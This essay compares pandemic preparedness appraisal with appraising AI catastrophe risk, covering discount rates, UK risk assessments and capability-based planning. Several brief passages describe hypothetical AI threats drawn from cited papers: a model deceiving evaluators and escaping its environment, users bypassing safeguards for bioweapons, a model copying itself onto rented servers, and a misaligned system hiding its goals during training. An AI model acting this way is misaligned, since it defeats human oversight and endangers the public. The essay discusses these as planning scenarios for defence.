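# What Pandemic Preparedness Appraisal Can Teach About Appraising AI Catastrophe Risk

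## How governments appraise spending on rare disasters

Governments regularly spend money preparing for disasters that have not happened yet. They stockpile antiviral drugs, raise flood walls and pay people to watch for earthquakes, and in most years nobody needs any of it. Governments use appraisal to decide beforehand whether such a measure is worth its price. Officials set out the options, compare their costs and benefits in a standard form, and pass the comparison to whoever controls the money. They can later check a road's benefits fairly easily by seeing whether people use it. When a measure guards against a rare disaster, the benefit is a loss that never occurs. Nobody can count that loss, so the appraiser has to work it out from estimates of how likely the disaster is and how much harm it would do.

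COVID-19 showed how poor those estimates had been for pandemics, and how little spending even the good ones had led to. Finance ministries now face a related task with artificial intelligence (AI), because prominent researchers and the heads of some AI companies have warned of harm on the scale of a pandemic or larger.

### The basic sum

Governments start with the expected loss. They multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. If a hypothetical hazard had a 2% chance of striking in any year and would do $100 billion of harm, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year.

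Now suppose a programme would cut the chance from 2% to 1.5%, and would also hold the harm to $80 billion if the disaster came anyway. Its yearly benefit is:

annual benefit = (reduction in probability × loss) + (remaining probability × reduction in loss)

That gives 0.5% of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion, plus 1.5% of $20 billion, or $0.3 billion. The total is $0.8 billion, which matches the fall in expected loss from $2 billion to $1.2 billion. Appraisers sometimes use the original probability in the second term. Here that would give a total of $0.9 billion, which is too high because it includes reduced damage from disasters the programme has already prevented. The error is trivial when a programme has little effect, but it grows as the programme becomes more effective.

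If the programme costs $200 million a year, its benefit-cost ratio (the present value of its benefits divided by that of its costs) is 4. That is very good, but the programme will probably look like a waste of money, because the disaster is unlikely to happen within ten years either way. The chance of ten years without it is about 86% with the programme and 82% without. A minister who cancels the programme in its third year will most likely never have to answer for the decision.

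The two terms also correspond to different kinds of spending. *Responding to Pandemic Risk* (Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues), the overview chapter of a reference work on health priorities, separates prevention from preparedness and response. Prevention, such as controls on the wildlife trade and on laboratories, reduces the probability of a pandemic, while most preparedness and response measures, such as oxygen supplies and vaccine factories, reduce the loss if one occurs.

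Hazards vary in size, and the largest can account for most of the expected loss. Sharma and colleagues report new modelling that puts the chance of a respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at roughly 20% over the next decade, with an average of about 2.5 million deaths a year. A 20% chance per decade is about 2.2% per year. If each such pandemic killed 20 million people, a round figure for COVID-19, the average would be only about 440,000 deaths a year. Most of the expected loss must therefore come from pandemics considerably worse than COVID-19, and an appraiser who models only a repeat of COVID-19 will miss most of it.

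### Valuing lives and later years

The $100 billion in the example might consist of $40 billion in lost output and property and 6,000 deaths. To add the two, an appraiser needs the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend on small risk reductions for each death it expects to avert. In the United States it is about $10 million, so 6,000 deaths come to $60 billion. The name is misleading because nobody is pricing a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die.

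Health agencies more often count quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as one, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction, so ten years at 0.8 count as eight. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economics consultants, Hayden Holmes points out that valuing statistical lives expresses both costs and benefits in pounds, whereas people cannot save or trade health as they do money. The choice of unit matters for pandemics because a death at 25 and a death at 85 count equally if the appraiser applies one value of a statistical life to everybody, but the death at 25 counts for far more in life years. Influenza pandemics typically hit younger people harder than COVID-19 did, so two pandemics with equal death tolls can differ considerably in life years lost.

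Then there is time. Governments treat a benefit that arrives later as worth less than the same benefit now, and they shrink it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. This is discounting, and the percentage is the discount rate, written *r*:

present value = expected net benefit in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

If the country in the example had to pay the whole ten-year cost of $2 billion at the start, the benefits would still add up to $8 billion over the decade. But at a discount rate of 3%, their present value would be about $6.8 billion, and the ratio of benefits to costs would fall from 4 to 3.4. Discounting hardly matters over ten years, but it can decide the result of an appraisal that covers fifty or a hundred.

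### The rulebooks

In Britain, the rules are in HM Treasury's *The Green Book*. The Treasury published the current edition in February 2026, changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, and has withdrawn the earlier editions. Departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow it when they propose significant public spending. Officials must also use it when they assess regulations. This matters for AI because a government may well act by placing duties on developers, without buying anything.

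The 2026 edition of the Green Book gives less weight to benefit-cost ratios than appraisers used to. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), officials should not reject a proposal because its ratio falls below some threshold, and a proposal with a ratio under one can still be good value if it has large benefits that are hard to express in money. Officials may use ratios to compare options for meeting the same objective, but not to rank proposals with different objectives. Taken at face value, this means they can't use ratios to rank an AI safety programme against a vaccine stockpile. Ministers still have to divide one budget between the two, so they must compare them using broader judgement.

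The headline discount rate had been 3.5% since 2003. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported that the Treasury had decided to cut it to 3%. The decision followed a review that the Treasury had commissioned from two economists, Freeman and Groom. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) reaches 3% by adding a premium of 1% to a risk-free rate of 2%. The premium is for the risk that an ordinary project's benefits rise and fall with the economy.

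The old 3.5% discount rate included one percentage point for catastrophic risk, so the possibility of catastrophe made future benefits count for less. Freeman and Groom argue that for some projects it should lower the rate instead. A pandemic programme delivers its benefits when society is in serious trouble, and an extra pound is worth more to people who have just become poorer. They recommend a rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance projects, with pandemic preparedness as a leading example. The University of York (2026) reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The 1.5% rate wouldn't automatically apply to an AI programme. Even on the review's own terms, a department would first have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified.

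The American counterpart is Circular A-4, in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to analyse regulations. A companion, Circular A-94, covers spending programmes. The Biden administration's November 2023 revision of Circular A-4 set a discount rate of 2%. In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies present results at both 3% and 7%. The choice between these rates can matter more to an appraisal's result than much of the careful work on its other inputs.

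| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Value today of $100 million in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Freeman and Groom's proposal for social insurance | $64 million |
| 2% | Circular A-4, 2023 text | $55 million |
| 3% | Green Book since October 2026; lower rate in Circular A-4, 2003 text | $41 million |
| 3.5% | Green Book before October 2026 | $36 million |
| 7% | Higher rate in Circular A-4, 2003 text | $13 million |

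A risk register, which is often confused with an appraisal, ranks hazards by how likely and how severe they are. It doesn't estimate how far any particular measure would reduce the probability or the loss. Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008, and pandemic influenza was at or near the top of it throughout the decade before COVID-19. Ministers could learn from that ranking that the hazard was large, but not what another £100 million would achieve. A hazard halfway down the list can have a cheap and effective remedy even when nobody has a useful way to spend money on the one at the top. Adding AI to a national register would therefore still leave governments without an estimate of what spending on it would achieve.

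### The pandemic record

Before 2020, governments that planned for pandemics planned mostly for influenza. Britain's main pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza, and the United States had adopted a national influenza strategy in 2005. This focus was reasonable because influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, making it the one pandemic hazard whose past events could more or less be counted. Health economists had also made the case for spending more. The previous edition of the same reference work, from 2017, included a chapter arguing that the economic risk from influenza pandemics received too little attention. But increases in spending rarely lasted. Sharma and colleagues describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which spending on preparedness jumps after a disaster and then falls. They blame tight budgets, systematic underestimation of the risk, and each country's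 weak incentive to pay for protection that benefits everybody.

The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus, and governments had to improvise border controls, mass testing and lockdowns. Later inquiries found fault with both the planning and the response. Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry criticised, among other things, the reliance on a single influenza scenario. The 20% per decade estimate also contradicts the belief, popular since the pandemic, that such an event comes once a century. In the same modelling, influenza is still the largest threat, with expected yearly losses about double those from new coronaviruses. Planners who concentrated on influenza had therefore identified the largest hazard, but they were not ready for a coronavirus.

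Larger investment cases came next. In 2021, an expert panel set up by the G20 countries asked for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding. The Biden administration's 2023 budget proposed prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, as a hedge against not knowing which virus will come next. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that preventing animal viruses from spilling over into people might cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year, but add that uncertainty about how well the measures work makes it hard to say how much to invest. They had few economic evaluations to draw on and based their list of priority measures largely on expert opinion. Even after a century of outbreaks, the effect of the spending is often the least certain quantity in a pandemic appraisal, and appraisers of AI catastrophe risk should expect at least as much uncertainty.

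### AI catastrophe, and the case for the comparison

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse. It could come from misuse, when people use a system for destructive ends, or from an accident, such as a hidden fault in a model that many hospitals and power grids depend on. It could also come from loss of human control, when a system pursues its own aims and people can no longer stop or correct it. Some writers use a much higher threshold. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* counts only events that kill at least 5 billion people, about 250 times the rounded COVID-19 figure above. Because definitions vary, anyone using a probability from this literature needs to check which event it refers to.

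*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these classes with three scenarios and examines whether the US government could detect and respond to each. In the first, competition pushes a developer to let a new system automate much of its AI research. Progress accelerates, tests show that the system can deceive people and may soon break out of its secure environment, and the evaluators doubt that they could tell if it was lying. In the second, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and so obtains the model itself. In the third, users get around the safeguards on a public model and use it to develop biological weapons. The resulting outbreak would be both a pandemic and an AI catastrophe, so if two departments each claimed the averted loss, the government would count it twice.

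Pandemics are a relevant comparison because health officials have long had to prepare for an emergency whose timing and form they cannot know. Akash Wasil, that paper's lead author, made the argument separately in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review. Federal policy at the time relied on model evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, and Wasil objected that nobody had settled what the government would do when a model failed one. The article proposes an office modeled on the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created after COVID-19. The new office would watch for threats that no agency covers, sort out who is responsible for what, run drills and have direct access to the president. Both pieces are partly out of date because they assume President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President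 Trump revoked in January 2025, but the problem of detecting a danger without having a plan for it does not depend on that order.

"Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks", an earlier paper by Seth Baum and colleagues, draws on a wider range of risks: biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroid collisions. One of its lessons is that the extreme severity of a risk is often not enough to make people act on it.

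These works are mainly about institutions and politics, while Shulman and Thornley address the appraiser's question more directly. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to people alive today, already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without any special concern for distant generations. From published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They call the AI estimates the most speculative, but add that their conclusion often requires only that the risk exceed some low value, which is the idea behind break-even analysis.

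### Where AI differs

Wasil's Georgetown article acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Scientists understand pathogens far better than they understand advanced AI models, and AI threats vary more in kind than biological threats do. The article also contrasts regulated biological laboratories with technology companies used to moving fast. That contrast is fair up to a point, but Sharma and colleagues find the reporting of laboratory accidents inconsistent. Four differences matter most to an appraiser because each complicates a particular part of the calculation.

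Pandemic modellers can extrapolate from historical outbreaks to worse ones, but there is no frequency data for AI catastrophes. The difference is partly one of degree. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that no event of any kind has killed 5 billion people, so pandemic modellers are also guessing at that extreme, though from a better starting point.

AI developers create the hazard as they compete to build more capable systems, whereas no company earns money by making influenza more transmissible. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how much care developers take, and they may also change their behaviour in response to government action. Some of this is true of engineered pathogens, but none of it is true of natural ones.

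The loss may be unrecoverable. Societies rebuilt after COVID-19 and could at least try to learn from it, but nobody could do either after extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The second half of the basic sum, which counts the benefit of limiting the damage, would then be at or near zero. Freeman and Groom treat such cases separately from standard discounting and suggest that real options methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open, handle extinction and other irreversible outcomes better.

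An AI catastrophe might also come without a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows people a larger danger of the same kind. Shulman and Thornley describe how this could happen. An advanced system whose goals differ from its developers' would have reason to perform well in training and hide the difference until AI systems were strong enough to defeat any human response. Pandemics usually produce visible signs. In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan flagged a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases, and by mid-January evidence was mounting that the virus was passing between people, but many health authorities still waited for definitive proof.

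## Choosing which scenarios to appraise

Before an appraiser can estimate the probability of a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, or the loss it would cause, someone has to describe one or more specific scenarios, because both numbers depend on what happens. The choice of scenarios largely determines the result, since an appraisal can count a measure's benefit only if the measure would help in at least one of them. Before COVID-19, British planners used pandemic scenarios in which mass testing and contact tracing would have shown almost no benefit.

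### How Britain reduced a hazard to one scenario

Until 2019 the Cabinet Office assessed domestic emergencies in a National Risk Assessment. It then merged this with a separate security assessment to form the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document on which the public National Risk Register is based. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published the 2019 method as part of its evidence.

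Under that method, the department responsible for a hazard wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, the single severe but plausible version that planners would prepare for. The department had to base it on sources such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. It then estimated the scenario's likelihood and scored its harm from zero to five on a long list of indicators, including deaths and disrupted transport. The Cabinet Office combined the scores and placed each scenario on a grid of likelihood against impact. Planners could then write specific plans for the scenarios that ranked high on both and rely on generic preparations for most of the others.

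Officials had good reasons to ask for one scenario per hazard. If one department submitted its worst case and another its best, nobody could compare them. Officials also wanted a short list, so they tried to leave out scenarios whose consequences closely resembled those of another entry. These rules suit a ranking much better than an appraisal, because the expected loss is a sum over every possible loss and a single scenario supplies only one of them.

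The planners' two scenarios for human infectious disease were an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other emerging disease. The Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) gives the figures from three successive assessments.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Other emerging disease: casualties | Other emerging disease: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
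| 2014 | Half the population | 750,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 30 million | 750,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 32.8 million | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

The planners' estimate of influenza deaths rose in 2019 only because they assumed more people would fall ill. Deaths were 2.5% of casualties in both the 2016 and 2019 estimates, so the planners' view of how deadly the disease would be had not changed.

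The Department of Health and Social Care based the other scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, a coronavirus outbreak that never became a pandemic. Expert advisers had said in 2013 that an event of this kind was likely, and that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The department nevertheless made SARS the sole basis for this scenario's worst case. As a result, the assessments included no pandemic caused by a disease other than influenza, and no scenario with between about a thousand and three-quarters of a million deaths, the range in which COVID-19 fell.

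The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about what the government would do. The influenza scenario left out all countermeasures because nobody could predict how well they would work against a new virus. The 2019 scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. An appraisal based on these scenarios would have rejected a 2019 request to fund national testing and tracing, even if its arithmetic were correct. Tracing would have had no benefit in the influenza scenario, because the planners treated the spread as unstoppable, and more tracers would have had no benefit in the SARS-like scenario, because the existing ones had already stopped the outbreak.

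### The Inquiry's five criticisms

Hallett found five faults in the assessments. One was that the planners relied too heavily on a single pandemic scenario and assumed that it would represent other pandemics well enough. She concluded that a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, and that leaving it out was a fundamental error by the health department and the Cabinet Office. She therefore rejected the claim, made to the Inquiry by several witnesses and departments, that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Her judgement seems fair even allowing for hindsight, because the planners already had one scenario with a SARS-like disease and another with pandemic-scale spread, and they needed only to combine them.

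They also planned for the impact of the disease and gave little thought to preventing its spread. The influenza strategy of 2011 assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die, or up to 837,500 people in the 2020 population. Planners aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that neglecting prevention was a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. Hancock had by then run the department for about 18 months without replacing the strategy, so he had some interest in blaming it. England's chief medical officer, Christopher Whitty, only "half" agreed, because a government also needs a practical plan for when all else fails. Either way, the fault is serious for an appraiser, because if planners take the deaths as given, no preventive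 measure will appear to have any benefit, however cheap it is.

The planners mostly assessed emergencies one at a time, so they missed how one could set off another. In particular, they did not count the damage the response to a pandemic might do. An official board noted in April 2022 that lockdown accounted for part of a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020, and that the government still had no full risk assessment for such restrictions. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that the Treasury had never planned for the whole population staying at home for months. Government spending on COVID-19 will probably exceed £376 billion. An appraiser who leaves out the cost of the response will understate the loss from a pandemic, and therefore the benefit of preventing one.

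Hallett's fourth criticism is that the assessments gave too little weight to long-term vulnerability. Britain entered the pandemic with poor and unequal health and with hospitals near capacity. The assessments took account of age and existing illness but paid little attention to poverty and other reasons why some people would suffer more from the virus or the restrictions. Vulnerability affects the total loss as well as its distribution, because the same virus kills more people in a less healthy population.

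Finally, the planners did not connect the assessment to what the country could do. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly asserted that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and is not satisfied that it existed. Hallett recommends that planners identify the capabilities a risk calls for, then recalculate the risk in light of the capabilities the country has. An appraiser does something close to this recalculation when comparing the expected loss with and without a measure.

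Reform has been slow. The Royal Academy of Engineering told the government in September 2021 to write a range of scenarios for each risk, and Hallett made a similar recommendation in 2024. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that officials still set one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. They are reviewing whether to consider several, and from 2027 will apply what they learn. They have at least corrected the pandemic entry, which now allows for all five routes of transmission. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the hazard as "disease X", an unknown pathogen.

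### Putting AI through the same method

An AI catastrophe may not get even one scenario. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. They add that it treats AI as a chronic driver of other risks, not as an acute risk. The official documents only partly support these claims.

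The two-year horizon did apply in 2019, when officials included a risk only if there was a credible possibility of it occurring in that time. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said in evidence quoted by a speaker in a House of Lords debate, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). The same speaker named artificial general intelligence among the risks for which planning was inadequate.

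The UK government has since extended the horizon from two years to five for non-malicious risks in the 2023 register, a decision that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed. Mengesha and colleagues cite sources from 2018 and 2021, which predate the change. An AI accident would now be assessed over five years, as presumably would an unintended loss of control, but misuse would still be assessed over two. The government keeps the shorter period for malicious risks because they can change much more quickly. That is a reason to distrust a forecast for year four, but the risk in that year still matters. If a country needs three years to build a defence against AI-assisted attacks, a two-year assessment will show the need for it too late.

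The 2019 method also set a likelihood floor. A risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. (The document converts this to 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%.) The 2014 and 2016 assessments had used 1 in 20,000 over five years, which is about the same rate. Officials could include an attack that didn't meet the floor if they had credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that Britain was vulnerable to it. AI misuse could qualify this way. The UK government mentions no floor in its explanation of the current likelihood scale, where the lowest band covers everything below 0.2%.

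A fixed probability floor is hard to defend in an expected-loss calculation because it ignores severity. An event with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all 67 million people in Britain would cause an expected 670 deaths a year. The SARS-like scenario of 2019, which officials did include, would cause only 200 deaths a year even if it happened every year. But the floor probably isn't why AI is left out. Few people who take AI catastrophe seriously would put its chance below 1 in 1,000 over a decade, which is roughly ten times the floor.

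Two other rules in the 2019 method look like bigger obstacles. Officials could set a risk aside for lack of evidence to assess it, and they wanted scenarios based on things like data and precedent. AI catastrophe has no precedent, and the evidence on it is largely tests on existing models and expert judgement. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and concluded that the assessment did too little to explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. An official who follows both rules conscientiously can still leave out the least understood hazards, which may be among the worst.

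Mengesha and colleagues are right that the UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks wear a country down over many years, whereas acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method, and its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them. In February 2026 the government received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis pointed to AI's existing place among the chronic risks.

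The next register came out that July. Its additions include a "digital resilience failure", two risks to data infrastructure and a cyber attack on water supplies. None of the additions described in the government's guide is a loss-of-control scenario. The public register omits some highly sensitive risks, so a classified loss-of-control scenario could exist.

Although AI is classed as a chronic risk, it can still affect how acute risks are appraised, because departments must now show how chronic risks interact with acute events and make them worse. An official could therefore raise the estimated likelihood of a biological attack because AI makes one easier to carry out. The accident in which one faulty model disrupts many hospitals would fit fairly well under digital resilience failure. Loss of control does not clearly fit under any acute entry.

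Even when planners can add an AI risk to an existing entry, they may think only of that entry's usual countermeasures. A health department that treats AI-assisted bioterrorism as a kind of outbreak will naturally think of vaccines and hospital beds. It has less reason to think of restricting what information users can get from a public model, and it may lack the power to require this. The planners would then prepare for the impact and neglect prevention, as they did with influenza.

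### Starting from capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose another way to choose scenarios under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Planners start from a wide range of possible crises and ask what the government would need to be able to do in each. They then look for capabilities that would help in many of these crises, and for cheap protection against the worst ones. Defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already use similar methods. This can work even when people disagree about a crisis's probability, because they can often still agree on what it would require. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, a government would need someone to notice, an agency in charge, and the legal power to have the machines switched off, whether the chance of this happening was 1% or 0.001%.

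The planners begin by building a library of scenarios. The paper covers four classes of crisis and, for each class, uses three features with two possible values each. This gives eight combinations per class, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each combination.

| Class of crisis | Features that vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the capability; harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or has not begun improving itself |
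| Concentration of power in few hands | Intended or not; actor is authorised or not; AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biological | Intended or not; actor is authorised or not; few or many hold the capability |
| Cyber | Intended or not; few or many hold the capability; AI acts alone or a human approves |

In the biological class, one combination might be a terrorist using a widely available model. The opposite might be an accident at one of a few licensed laboratories that have an advanced design tool. A planner considering bioweapons would think of the terrorist right away but could easily forget the laboratory. When several scenarios fit the same combination, the planners choose the most severe.

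The grid is meant to stop planners from filling the library with whatever threats currently preoccupy them. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s, when terrorism dominated American security policy, and they skewed the list towards it at the expense of other threats. Mengesha and colleagues note that the list kept this skew long after the threats had changed. Their own grid doesn't remove bias, as they admit, because somebody still chooses the classes and features, but it does make those choices visible. The grid also seems harder to fill than it looks, since four classes of eight should yield 32 scenarios, but the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another.

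Next, the planners list capabilities, each consisting of an action and the thing it acts on, such as cutting off a deployed model. They rate every capability against every scenario. Three questions have yes-or-no answers:

- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government put it to use in time without having prepared it?
- Would the response fail without it?

The raters then score effectiveness and side effects from one to three. The side-effects score partly addresses Hallett's complaint about linked risks. For example, shutting down a model that hospitals rely on might contain a crisis but also harm patients, and the rater has to record both effects.

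Last, a government applies a decision rule. Under the "no-regret" rule, for example, a capability's score is:

number of scenarios in which it is needed, with effectiveness ≥ 2 and side effects ≤ 2

A government worried mainly about extinction could count only the most severe scenarios, and only capabilities that are effective and have no substitute. It can change what it counts without redoing the ratings.

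In the pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves because they had no expert panel. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, and cutting off a deployed model met it in 32%. Mengesha and colleagues say the ranking is tentative, but suggest that if the rules still agree in a full study, a government could act before deciding how much risk it will accept. That seems optimistic, because four of the five rules require the same minimum effectiveness of two and so were always likely to agree, while the rule that disagreed requires a three.

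The number of scenarios a measure helps with also doesn't show how much benefit it brings. Suppose eight scenarios carry a combined expected loss of $2 billion a year, and two of them account for $1.6 billion. A containment team would cut the loss by 10% in those two, and a coordination office would cut it by 10% in the other six. The coordination office would help in more scenarios, but it would save $40 million a year, compared with $160 million for the containment team. The paper concedes that by not weighting the scenarios, the planners have in effect given them all the same weight.

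The method is still useful because it can replace a hard question with an easier one. In the example, if the two options cost the same, the containment team is the better choice whenever its two scenarios account for more than half of the expected loss. Experts who could never agree on eight probabilities might well agree on whether those two scenarios pass that threshold. An appraiser can therefore use the ratings to find promising measures and the judgements that decide between them, and then estimate costs and benefits for the few measures that remain.

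### The case for a single scenario

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach before the Inquiry. Hammond argued that no government can plan for everything, and that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken more people than the secretariat had. Hammond thought it was better to use good risk assessment to identify the necessary capabilities, and to adapt them quickly when something unexpected happened.

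Rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios takes 1,820 separate assessments, or several thousand if more than one expert does each. Mengesha and colleagues stopped after 13 capabilities because they lacked staff time. But the analysis costs little compared with the losses at stake. Suppose extra scenario work had cost £100 million over the decade before COVID-19, which is probably an overestimate. It would have paid for itself by reducing the £376 billion bill by less than 0.03%. That saving would have depended on ministers acting on the results, and past spending on preparedness gives little reason to assume they would have.

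A country also does not have to buy separate equipment for each scenario. Vallance told the Inquiry that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some generic capabilities are useful across many. Hammond's position is close to this but, unlike Hammond, Vallance also wanted several scenarios. Without them, it is difficult to know which capabilities are generic.

Some of Britain's influenza planning should have transferred to COVID-19, since plans for staff absence or large numbers of deaths don't depend much on which virus is responsible. The 2011 strategy was meant to be adaptable, and officials described Britain as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that that assumption "did not work out well in practice", and the government virtually abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived. The strategy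 lacked ways to control the spread, such as border screening, quarantine and large-scale contact tracing. Preparations for coping with a disaster seem to transfer better than preparations for stopping one, because different disasters can do similar damage but need quite different measures to stop them.

The same is probably true of AI. The government now prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as disrupted essential services, and this would help after an AI-assisted cyber attack. In the pilot, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the share of each class's demands that a government without special preparation could not meet. It was 36% for cyber and 38% for biological crises, but 57% for concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. These estimates rest on a handful of people's ratings, but the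 difference is plausible because states have long experience of outbreaks and computer attacks and none of containing an AI system that resists them.

An appraiser with a small budget doesn't need 28 scenarios. Another scenario is worth writing if it could change which measures look worthwhile, and a second version of the same cyber attack usually won't. One case each of misuse, accident and loss of control would cover a good deal, provided the appraiser states what they assume the government does in each and includes a version that starts early enough for prevention to work. The three scenarios from Wasil and colleagues are a reasonable start, though two involve theft or misuse and none involves a plain accident.

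### Would the mistake recur?

Under Britain's current method, planners would probably choose the wrong scenarios for AI. For pandemics, they relied too much on influenza, which was a sensible first choice. AI has no comparable first choice, and officials are more likely to treat it as something that makes cyber attacks and outbreaks worse, and to leave loss of control without a scenario. The 2026 register shows how recent events shape the list. The government based the digital failure entry on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024, revised the power-cut entry after the 2025 blackouts in Spain and Portugal, and added the attack on water supplies because of reported attacks. This is sensible, but it cannot produce a scenario for a disaster that has no smaller predecessor.

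The changes due from 2027 may not be enough for AI. Using several scenarios for each listed risk could have covered a coronavirus pandemic, because infectious disease was already on the list, but AI would first need its own entry as an acute risk. Until it has one, a department that wants to appraise an AI safety measure will have to write the loss-of-control scenario itself.

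## Estimating probability without past catastrophes to count

Every scenario in an appraisal needs a yearly probability. Pandemic planners could at least estimate one from past pandemics, but they had very few to count. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials gave him a briefing note on pandemic influenza, which Hallett quotes. They put the chance of a pandemic in any given year at 3%, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century", and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000.

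### A probability and a death toll that don't match

The 3% is the chance of any influenza pandemic, while the 750,000 is the toll of a very severe one, so multiplying them to get 22,500 expected deaths a year would overstate the risk. The three pandemics behind the 3% killed about 228,000 people in Britain in 1918 to 1920, 5,000 in the late 1950s and 37,500 a decade later.

Officials had already made this distinction in the 2016 risk assessment, included in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza* (2024). They estimated the probability of a pandemic within five years at three levels of severity: 15% for one with tens of thousands of deaths, 5% for the worst case, and at most 0.5% for one that killed millions. The table below converts these to rough yearly probabilities, assuming 30,000 deaths for the mildest level and 3 million for the most severe.

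| Pandemic | Deaths | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 30,000 | 3% | 900 |
| Reasonable worst case | 750,000 | 1% | 7,500 |
| Far worse | 3 million | 0.1% at most | 3,000 at most |
| Total | | about 4% | about 11,400 |

The corrected total is about half of 22,500, even though it also includes pandemics worse than the planners' worst case, which account for about a quarter of the expected deaths. Officials valued the harm in the worst case at about £2 trillion, so using an annual probability of 3% instead of the correct 1% would add £40 billion a year to the expected loss.

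Even 1% is probably too high for 750,000 deaths, because officials again matched the probability of one event to the deaths from a worse one. They chose 1% because one pandemic in the past century, that of 1918, had a case fatality ratio (the share of people with symptoms who die) similar to the one they assumed. But the British death toll in 1918, scaled to the 2016 population, would be only about 350,000. Officials reached 750,000 by also assuming that half the country would fall ill, a combination they admitted was improbable.

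In the 2019 assessment included in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), officials put the chance of the worst case at 1% to 2% a year and rated their confidence in that likelihood as high. One event in a century can't support such high confidence, because by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.6% a year.

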